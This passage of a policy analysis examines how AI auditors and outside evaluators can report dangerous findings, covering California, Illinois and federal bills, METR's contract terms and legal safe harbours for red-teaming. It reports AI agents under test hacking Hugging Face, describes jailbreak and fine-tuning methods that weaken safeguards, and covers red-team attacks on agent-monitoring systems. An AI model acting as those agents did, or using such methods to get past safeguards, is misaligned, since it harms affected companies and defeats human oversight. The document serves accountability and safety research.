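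Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year. Under the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the report summarises the IVO's methods and describes changes in its governance or funding, but does not have to include its findings. An IVO could therefore discover that a released model can attack a power grid and leave this out of its annual report, and the report would still count as complete and accurate.

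SB 813 neither requires the IVO to warn an authority nor gives it immunity. Only the company that commissions the audit gains a legal advantage. If someone sues over harm from the company's AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The company could present the audit as a sign of care, while the injured person could ask what the company did about the findings.

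The agency's rules might partly fill the gap. The agency must consider suspending or ending an IVO's designation for conduct that "reasonably calls into question" its integrity, and it could decide that silence about a grave danger counts as such conduct. That would give IVOs a reason to report, but such a rule might not protect them from a lawsuit for breach of contract.

The state may add requirements. The executive order directed the agency to work with national experts and send the governor recommendations by 16 November 2026. The subjects included independent checks of frontier developers' safety reports and risk assessments, a government-verified "kill switch", and placing IVO staff at the laboratories.

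### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. Those rules closely follow SB 53. In the invented case, a competent auditor should compare the published safety report with the developer's internal results and notice the missing test. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to describe and explain any material deviation from the rules. The Act forbids the auditor and developer to have a financial interest in each other, and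 the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result.

The finding could still fail to reach anyone who can act on it. The auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted version and send the same version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and a description of how a model broke into a simulated grid could fit all three. If either office asks for the report itself, it again gets a redacted copy under the Act. Officials would at least know that the developer had removed something, because Illinois, like California, makes developers describe their redactions. They could then demand an explanation, but they would need legal powers from outside the Act to see the original.

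Reports can also reach the state late. If a developer releases a model just after an annual audit, the next auditor could find the omission a year later, and the state would learn of it a month after that.

SB 315 does not require the auditor to contact the state or grant immunity for doing so. It allows the developer to impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor, with no exception for warnings about danger. An auditor, like any member of the public, could report a critical safety incident to the state, but the failed test does not count as one under either SB 315 or SB 53.

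The Act also does not protect the auditor's staff. Its whistleblower section binds only frontier developers and covers only employees responsible for critical safety risks, as in California. It is weaker than SB 53 in that it creates no private right to sue. Its list of civil penalties does not mention retaliation either, so a researcher like A would have to sue under the older Illinois Whistleblower Act. The exemption from public records requests also contains a drafting error. It covers employee reports "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A judge would probably see what the legislature meant, but an employee may not want to depend on that.

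### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit

Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the yearly compliance audit would apply to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The thresholds for continuous assessment by an IVO are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

The compliance audit is nearly identical to Illinois's. The auditor reports to the developer and has neither a duty to warn the government nor any immunity. The main improvement is a separate clause that would require the developer to send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Read literally, this clause covers the audit report, but another clause entitles the Under Secretary only to a redacted copy of the report on request. Congress could remove the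 contradiction by deleting the clause on redacted copies.

The rules for the largest developers resemble the European model much more closely. At least every six months, a federal IVO would send its assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit or delay the government's copy. The IVO's lead assessor would have to certify that the report omits nothing material.

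If the IVO decided between those reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, or that the developer had given the government inaccurate information about its corrective work, it would have seven days to file a supplement. The developer would then have seven days to tell the IVO how it would respond, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. Both the response and the IVO's opinion would have to reach the Under Secretary within 21 days of the supplement.

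The Secretary of Commerce would receive the IVO's 72-hour referrals of imminent catastrophic risk and could suspend or restrict the model. An IVO could also refer violations of the assessment rules to the US attorney general and to any state attorney general who has opted in. That permission is useful when the IVO has evidence of a violation but cannot honestly call the danger imminent.

Licensing would give the IVO another reason to report faults, even when it is unsure of them. The Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the fault and recommended adequate repairs.

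The 72-hour reporting period has the same weakness as the deadlines in Section 10A, because it starts only when the IVO reaches its own conclusion. The IVO must also make a difficult judgement, that safeguards fall short of an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that definition, an IVO that expects a model to produce new medicines could accept a good deal of risk and never trigger the reporting period.

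The IVO's immunity may also fail to protect it when it reports a danger, because the immunity covers only claims over catastrophic losses. If the IVO refers a model to the Secretary, who suspends it for a month, and the danger turns out to be a bug in the test, the developer could sue over its lost sales. No catastrophe has occurred, so the immunity does not clearly apply. The IVO would have a strong defence if the law compelled the referral, but it would have to argue this in court. Its defence would be weaker if the law permitted it to refer a violation but did not require it to. Congress could avoid the problem by copying Section 10A's bar on private lawsuits over the contents of a report.

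| Law or bill | Who gets the auditor's findings | Must or may the auditor warn an authority? | Immunity for warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10A | The board, and the SEC if the board does not notify it | Must, if the company leaves a material illegal act uncorrected | From private suits over the report to the SEC |
| EU audit rules | The company and its supervisor | Must, for serious breaches and threats to the company's survival | From claims for breach of confidentiality, if in good faith |
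| UK financial services law | The firm and its regulator | Must in listed cases, may in others | Same, if the auditor also reasonably believes the information is relevant |
| AB 1405 | The client | No duty; depends on the contract | None |
| SB 813 | The client | No duty; depends on the contract | None |
| SB 315 | The developer, which sends the state a redacted copy | No duty; the developer may require confidentiality | None |
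| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (pending) | The developer, which sends the government a copy | Same as SB 315 | None |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO (pending) | The government and the developer together | Must for imminent catastrophic risk, may for violations | Only from claims over catastrophic losses |

### Whether clients would hide more

A duty to report gives clients a reason to withhold information from auditors. Developers may talk freely to an evaluator who promises confidentiality, and may share doubts that nobody has written down. If the evaluator had to report serious findings to the government, managers might answer only the questions they were asked. They could also have lawyers commission the most sensitive tests and then claim that the results are privileged.

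Legislators can reply that an auditor with legal powers does not depend on the client's goodwill. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could demand unredacted records and access to systems and staff, and a developer that refused could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Any security rules the developer imposed would have to be narrowly tailored. The IVO would also have to describe any limit on its access in its report to the government, so the government would learn of a refusal. Illinois's law is weaker on this point. It gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" but does not mention interviews with staff and sets no separate penalty for withholding documents.

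This reply is only partly convincing, because an IVO that has never heard of the simulated grid might not request the results. A could tell the IVO about it, but neither SB 53 nor Illinois's law lists outside auditors among the people to whom a covered employee can safely disclose a danger. The developer could argue that A's disclosure was unprotected, even though A was answering an auditor's question. Adding auditors to the list would place little burden on developers, since the auditor is already entitled to the information.

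In financial law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also forbids a public company's officers and directors from fraudulently misleading its auditor. Neither Illinois's law nor the audit clauses of the FRONTIER Act include an equivalent rule. A manager who hid the failed test from an AI auditor might break some other law, but a specific ban would be easier to enforce.

The objection is much stronger for voluntary work. A public company must have its accounts audited, so it cannot escape Section 10A by doing without an auditor, but a developer that hires outside testers by choice can stop hiring them. If California attached a duty to report to SB 813 while audits remained optional, developers might avoid IVOs, and the state would learn less than before. Illinois is the natural place for a state to try a duty to report, because its large developers will have to hire an auditor anyway.

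### What the rules would mean for B's firm

B's firm currently has no duty to report under any of these laws. Section 10A does not apply because the firm does not audit accounts, and the FRONTIER Act is only a bill.

AB 1405 might eventually cover some of the firm's work. Testing whether a model can attack a power grid is probably not an audit of compliance with state law, because it measures an ability. But B's test also showed that the safeguards failed. If the developer's published framework relies on those safeguards, SB 53 requires the developer to maintain them, so checking them might count as a covered audit. The firm would then need to register from 2029. It would still send its findings only to the developer, but B would gain the right to report the firm for leaving out a result.

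The firm could also become the developer's auditor, but this is difficult if it has already been the developer's tester. Under AB 1405, it could not audit a risk assessment that it had itself carried out for the developer. Illinois does not expressly ban this, but it would be awkward for the firm to judge whether the developer had reported the firm's own test fairly. Developers and testing firms may have to decide early whether each firm will test or audit.

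If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced and an IVO hired B's firm to run the cyber tests for an assessment, the firm could have the IVO's full duty to report without the immunity that is supposed to come with it. The bill makes a subcontractor "stand in the place of" the IVO and imposes all the IVO's obligations on it for the work it does. If the firm concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would therefore have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. But the immunity covers only an IVO that held a licence at the time of the assessment, and a subcontractor need not have one.

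In the invented case, the developer hired the firm directly and no statute required the test. Whether the firm may warn anyone about the result depends almost entirely on the contract it signed.

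## What contracts allow outside evaluators to publish

An outside evaluator's agreement with the developer sets out what the evaluator may examine and who may hear about the results. Developers rarely publish these agreements, but some evaluators describe their terms. The fullest accounts come from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers of advanced AI are on track to lose control of it.

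### The terms that matter

Suppose B's firm has a contract that lets the developer "review" any report before publication. If this is only a right to comment, the developer can point out mistakes, but the firm can ignore its comments. A right to redact lets the developer remove confidential details, and a right of approval lets it block the report. The failed test is confidential, so a right to redact could let the developer remove B's main finding. Readers would then learn that something was missing only if the contract let the firm tell them.

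An outside evaluator may not be free to say that it tested a model. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy, and the strictest covers information about unreleased models, including which developer METR is working with. Only the researchers directly involved have this information, and they use codenames. This protects developers from leaks, but it also means that outsiders won't know to ask about the results.

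A contract may also let the evaluation firm publish only answers to agreed questions. If the firm agreed to measure whether the model could attack a power grid, it might have no right to report that the model's safeguards had failed. A developer that can end the work at any time can stop it after the first bad result, and one that can withhold the fee can also use that to pressure the firm.

Finally, a contract can bar the firm from giving results to the press but still allow it to give them to a regulator. Without such an exception, B's firm has little legal protection if it goes to a regulator, since most laws that override NDAs protect individuals rather than firms.

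### How METR's terms have changed

METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude were entirely under NDA. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. In the same post, METR warned readers not to call this work an audit. Some later agreements let METR publish if the developer approved. For example, METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

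METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. For a review in October 2025, METR (2025) received unredacted internal material and asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions its assessment depended on. METR could not publish the answers, so readers could not check part of its reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also assessed what Anthropic planned to redact from the public version. METR (2026) said in its announcement of that review that it would publish an update if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinions.

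A review like this would suit the invented case well, because the reviewer could compare the safety report with the evidence behind it. But if the developer left the failed test out of both the report and the evidence, the reviewer might honestly conclude that the report was sound.

In early 2026 METR got better terms from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. METR sent each company a private report and asked which non-public facts it could use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the companies had no right to approve the public report and received a draft a week before publication for notice only.

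METR admits that these terms did not make the companies robustly accountable. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without public notice. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions, and it dropped some unflattering claims that it considered both hard to defend and not very relevant. It also set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, to keep good relations with the companies. One reader commented that the evaluator has a greater need for the relationship than the company has for the evaluation.

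If B's firm had worked under these terms, the developer could have read about the failed test in the private report and then left the study. The public would not have known that the developer had taken part.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

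METR's *Updates* shows that on 28 July, the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, METR had set out the questions such an investigation should answer. The agreement covered seven questions about an 18-day period. Six closely resembled METR's own, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how extensive the security breach was and how the company planned to fix the problems. B's finding concerns safeguards that failed, so an agreement with this scope would not have covered it.

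OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. In its first two drafts, METR noted gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total. They had started with about 285 transcripts of individual agents' work and ended with roughly 1,300. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no evidence to the contrary.

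OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but kept the right to redact any other non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. It also removed some figures and some background on how the main model was trained and used. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. METR stated at the top of the public report that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

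B's firm would benefit if it could make a statement like that. If the developer deleted the failed test, the firm could still announce that its report lacked information important to its conclusions, and regulators would know to ask about it. The developer might therefore prefer to leave the result in. However, the statement depends on the evaluator's judgement of what is important. METR says concern about discouraging future investigations influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

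A reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* praised the investigators but said their report was not truly independent, because their access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the company in a letter on 9 September whether it had restricted any information for METR and Redwood (Blumenthal (2026)). METR had already answered part of this question by listing in its report what was out of scope, so even a modest right to disclose the terms of an investigation can help a legislator decide what to ask.

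Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted in Common Dreams, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion. They proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in experts such as METR.

The public also needs to know which claims an evaluator has checked. METR did not see OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* before publication, and the agreement did not cover confirming its claims. However, the report states that METR's outside assessment informed OpenAI's analysis, which could give the impression that METR had endorsed that analysis.

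### Other evaluators and a common standard

Some evaluators' findings appear in the developer's own safety report. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it. Anthropic included this advice in the report it published with the finished model in May 2025. Developers will therefore sometimes publish an unwelcome finding, but Anthropic controlled the report, and if another company had cut such a finding from its own, readers could not have told.

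The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers. It publishes some results and keeps others confidential for commercial or security reasons. When a model fails one of its tests, at least a public body knows about the failure, although the institute is not a regulator and cannot order a developer to withdraw a model.

OpenAI said in a November 2025 post on external testing that it reviews its outside assessors' publications for confidential information and factual accuracy, and that their payment never depends on their results. Member companies of the industry's own association say in a report that outside assessments can add independence and build confidence in safety claims (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). The companies recommend such assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each developer to decide when to use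 them.

Evaluators have begun to agree on minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. METR's *Careers* page lists AEF-1 among the standards METR has contributed to. The standard would help B's firm only if the firm and the developer agreed to follow it, but asking for a published standard is easier to justify than asking for special treatment.

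### Who pays the evaluator

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. Donations provide most of its income, though it refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August it announced funding commitments of around $71 million over six months, so it could stay funded if a developer stopped cooperating, but it would lose access that much of its work depends on.

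The developer may be the largest customer of B's firm. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay for assessments through a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could start. A firm's income would then depend less on its findings. The developer could still refuse to let a particular firm test its models, so the fund would need some say in which firms get access.

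### The move to embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators at AI companies. His essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

METR had already tried something similar on a small scale. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, and METR published an account in March 2026. In October it published another, on a three-week exercise at OpenAI with a Redwood employee. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, so some embedded evaluators have been able to publish unfavorable findings. But these were short projects on a single subject. Someone who works at a developer for a year will see far more that the company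 considers confidential, and will lose more if the company ends the arrangement.

An embedded evaluator needs written rights both to publish and to contact an authority before relying on either, because a chief executive's public promise is not a contract.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, provides for an outside auditor, internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so an auditor could not use it to defend a disclosure that broke a confidentiality clause.

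California may go further and place independent verification organisations (IVOs) inside frontier developers. Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 requires advice on this by 16 November. According to Mondaq, the Government Operations Agency had to consider whether the idea was feasible and would work, and whether to extend incident reports to cover loss of control.

The order does not place anyone inside a company or give evaluators any right to publish. It also raises the idea of having IVOs check transparency reports, which would probably help the public more than embedding alone because an IVO could notice that the developer had omitted a test. But unless California required IVOs to send their findings to the state, an embedded IVO might tell only the developer about the omission.

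### The aircraft certification law of 2020

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has long let manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work. These employees judge designs and test results on the FAA's behalf, but the manufacturer pays them and decides whether to promote them.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and drew attention to this conflict of interest. Congressional investigators obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the certification employees who responded reported undue pressure. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020.

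The Act forbids supervisors at makers of large aircraft to interfere with these employees' certification work. Interference includes harassing or threatening employees to influence them, and giving them duties that conflict with the work. The FAA can fine the supervisor personally. Employees must report interference to a designated office in the company, which must investigate and tell the FAA. The company may not forbid employees to talk to the FAA directly.

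An AI law could copy most of the Act's protections. A manager who told an embedded evaluator to soften a finding would risk a personal fine, and the evaluator could contact the regulator at any time. The Act gives certification employees no right to publish, but B mainly wants a regulator to know about the failed test.

There are two reasons to expect less from such a law in AI. First, an expert panel that the Act created reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised to reduce opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff decisions. Second, a manufacturer needs people to do certification work because it cannot sell an airliner until the FAA certifies it. An AI developer needs no certificate to release a model, so it could simply dismiss its evaluators.

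### Would developers grant less access?

Developers could respond to stronger publication rights by inviting fewer evaluators, showing them less, or choosing firms that ask for weaker rights. METR was concerned enough about this to let companies leave its joint study without public disclosure. If a developer stopped outside testing altogether, B's firm would never find the fault, and a right to publish would not help.

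Events in 2026 suggest that the trade-off is weaker than this implies. METR says its joint study gave it both more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier evaluations did. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI provided more data after METR recorded the gaps. Developers have a reason to accept terms that make an outside report credible if they want the public to believe it.

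But this evidence comes from a few developers that chose to take part. They kept the right to redact, and OpenAI was under heavy public scrutiny when it invited METR in. A small company that isn't facing a scandal might react differently. It would also have more reason to refuse a clause that let evaluators publish anything than one that let them publish only general conclusions.

Developers also have good reason to worry about leaks and insist on strong security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

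A right to report confidentially to an authority avoids most of these problems, and a developer that refuses even this is mainly protecting itself from the regulator. The objection is also much weaker once the law requires an outside audit, as Illinois law will from 2028, because a developer then cannot keep auditors out altogether.

### Clauses that would let B report

The clauses below are a proposal. Some adapt terms that METR has disclosed, while others come from statutes or have no clear precedent.

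| Proposed clause | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| The firm may report any serious danger it finds, even if it falls outside the agreed questions. | No clear precedent |
| The developer has two weeks to correct errors and to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. It may not block the report. | METR's joint study, which gave companies one week's notice |
| The firm may always publish the model version, dates, scope and limits of its work, and may say if the developer removed something important. | The Hugging Face investigation, in part |
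| If the developer describes the tests in its own safety report, the firm may say whether the description is accurate and complete. | METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, in part |
| The firm and its staff may give the full results in confidence to any authority responsible for the danger, without telling the developer. | The 2020 aircraft law's protection for contact with the FAA |
| If the developer ends the work early, the firm may say so, and the developer must still pay the agreed fee. | No clear precedent |
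| The developer may not cancel the contract, withhold payment or demand that someone leave the project because of a report. | The EU Whistleblower Directive, in part |

With these clauses, B's firm could send the test log to California's attorney general as soon as it saw the safety report. It could also say publicly that the report's account of the cyber tests was incomplete, without describing the attack. B's contract with the firm would need the same exception for reports to authorities. Otherwise, the firm could report the result but B would still be barred from doing so.

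The developer could still hire a different evaluator next time. A multi-year contract would reduce that risk, as would a fixed payment if the developer ended the relationship within a year of a report. The evaluator may struggle to get either if its competitors will work without them. AEF-1 or a later standard could make the clauses a normal condition of outside testing, but a developer could still look for an evaluator that ignored the standard.

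If B's firm can get only one of the clauses, it should ask for the right to report to an authority, which burdens an honest developer very little. A state legislature could also require that right in every evaluation contract, much as SB 53 already stops frontier developers from using contracts to silence their own safety staff.

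## Legal protection for researchers who test models without permission

B's firm can at least try to negotiate its contract, but an independent researcher must accept the developer's terms of service or go without the model. Independent researchers have still found many flaws in released models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists examples, including safeguards that failed in less common languages and safeguards that a customer could remove by training the model a little further.

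A developer that objects to testing without permission can close the researcher's account or sue. The lawsuit could allege a breach of the terms of service, a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, or a violation of Section 1201 of US copyright law, which forbids bypassing digital locks.

### Terms of service

A developer's terms usually include a usage policy that lists what people may not ask a model for, such as malware or hate speech. A researcher who tests whether the safeguards block malware has to ask the model for it, which breaks the contract. The developer may then close the researcher's account, often without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

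Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during work in the public interest. Midjourney did this most often. It repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist who had helped show that its image generator could closely imitate copyrighted images. Suspended users got no refund, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. Southen is a co-author of the paper, so this account reflects his side of the dispute.

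Suspensions also affect what people study. One team comparing jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspension, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). Longpre and colleagues add that some researchers choose milder subjects to avoid trouble. Their evidence comes from informal conversations and, as they point out, excludes anyone who gave up the work entirely.

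Lawsuits are less common. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hate speech on the platform. X claimed, among other things, that the group had broken its terms of service by collecting posts automatically. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. An academic with no legal budget might have withdrawn the report before the ruling.

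### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The CFAA makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. The computer's owner can also sue, but usually only if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. If breaking the terms of service counted as exceeding authorised access, every jailbreak could be a crime.

The Supreme Court mostly removed that danger in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for his job. The Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. A researcher who sends a forbidden prompt from a valid account seems to be in much the same position as the sergeant. But the Court did not decide whether a contract alone, without a technical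 barrier, can put part of a computer off limits.

The risk rises sharply once the developer has told a particular researcher to stay away. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook sent a start-up a letter ordering it to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but the start-up carried on. The federal appeals court that covers California held that continuing after the letter was enough for a CFAA claim, though breaking the terms of use alone would not have been.

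AI companies have already described unwelcome testing as hacking. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued in court that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to obtain its evidence.

Criminal prosecution is a smaller risk. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the CFAA. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to promote security or safety. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent companies from suing, and the department can change it without congressional approval.

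### The Copyright Office's decision on AI research

Section 1201 forbids people to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Cracking the encryption on a DVD is a typical example. AI systems contain copyrighted software, so researchers feared that a jailbreak might also count as circumvention. A copyright owner can claim at least $200 for each act of circumvention. If every jailbreak prompt counted as a separate act, a researcher who used 10,000 of them in an experiment could owe $2 million.

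Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One already covers good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, a petitioner named Weiss requested another for research on bias in generative AI. Academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" research more broadly, including research on discrimination and harmful outputs.

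The U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing, mainly because it did not think Section 1201 prevented the research in the first place. It went through the methods that the researchers had described:

- **New accounts.** Most trial courts have held that logging in with valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the user has no right to use them. Breaking into the login system itself could be.
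- **Rate limits**, which cap how quickly a user may send requests. A program that pauses between requests is staying within the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to write one.
- **Jailbreak prompts.** A safeguard lets through an almost infinite variety of prompts, so it does not work like a lock, and the system processes a jailbreak much as it does any other prompt. The Office thought that adding strings of seemingly random text to a prompt came closest to circumvention, but it doubted that even this qualified.
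- **Fine-tuning**, or training a model further on new data. This can weaken safeguards by accident, which suggests that they were not an effective lock.

The Office thought that all four tests of fair use would probably favour the researchers. But it concluded that the researchers' real obstacle was the companies' control over their own platforms, which no copyright exemption could remove. It quoted Longpre and colleagues' own warning that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions.

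The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, took a different view, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The head of the Copyright Office suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to handle the problem. The Librarian adopted all her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Suzy Wilson, an official, stressed in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself.

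Researchers did not get the exemption, but they can cite the Office's analysis if a developer sues. The analysis offers less protection than an exemption would, because a court may disagree with it and the Office limited its conclusions to the evidence it had. It could also become outdated. For example, if a developer put a model's cyber abilities behind a separate login for approved users, that login would look much more like an access control than safeguards that respond to the wording of a prompt do.

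The next round of exemption reviews has started. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, petitions for new exemptions were due on 24 August 2026, and the first comments on the ten proposed classes are due on 7 December. The Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, so the security research exemption should continue until October 2030.

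### The two safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. In one, the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue or threaten anyone who does research in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. It waives the terms of service that would forbid the research and makes no claim under Section 1201. If someone else sues the researcher, the company helps make it known that the research was done in good faith.

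The company also declares the research "authorized" under the CFAA. This may be the most valuable part, because a prosecutor or state official would then find it hard to argue that the researcher lacked authorisation. But the company cannot waive other criminal laws. Asking an image generator for child sexual abuse material may be illegal whatever the purpose, and only a government can make an exception.

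Under the technical safe harbour, the company promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers' accounts, and to reinstate any that it suspends by mistake. It offers an appeals process that outsiders can see. It also runs an access programme with independent and timely review, and does not refuse research because the results might embarrass it.

In return, researchers must:

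- test only the systems that the policy covers
- report vulnerabilities promptly
- keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would be illegal
- avoid disrupting services, destroying data or harming other users
- stop testing if they come across someone else's private data, report it at once and delete their copies

Under the proposal, the company could not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. If a dispute about the legal safe harbour reached a court, the researcher would have to show that they had followed the rules. To handle account access, a university or non-profit could approve researchers in advance, let them use its own account, and answer for any misuse. Meta has shared social media data through the University of Michigan in a similar way. A company that wanted to keep control of approvals could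 instead submit its account suspensions to independent review. Advance approval would help little if companies worked with only a few partners, so the proposal suggests that a US government programme that shares AI resources should help choose the partners.

### What companies promised in 2024 and since

The paper's survey of seven companies in March 2024 is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta paid outsiders for reporting security flaws, and some promised not to sue. But Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith. Only Google and Inflection told users why they had been penalised, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the paper, so public pressure of this kind can work, though the paper described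 the new wording as ambiguous.

Three months later, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) raised the problem with policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They argued that companies still implicitly threatened to ban people who exposed safety flaws, and that Congress encouraged protection for security research but not for AI safety research.

Companies have since become more willing to accept reports of some failures. In August 2024 Anthropic began offering rewards to invited researchers for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous subjects. Google opened a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025 but excluded jailbreaks, which it prefers users to report through the product. OpenAI invites anyone to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws", a phrase that does not obviously cover biased or deceptive answers.

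The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. For their riskiest models, signatories agree to give some outside evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet conditions much like those in the 2024 proposal. A signatory normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. But each signatory chooses the evaluators under its own published criteria, so a researcher who was not chosen and tests a model through an ordinary account does not get this protection.

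On 20 January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes through which outsiders report flaws, launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that companies can adopt for research on their AI systems. It extends a 2022 statement that covers ordinary software. HackerOne offers the two separately, so a company can authorise security research without authorising AI research. CyberScoop reports that the new statement is meant to cover AI safety and unintended behaviour.

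The new statement binds only the AI developers that adopt it, and it is unclear which have. A researcher needs to check that a developer's own policy includes the promise before testing its models. HackerOne may have a better chance of persuading companies than academics did, because many companies already use it to receive security reports.

### Security flaws and other findings

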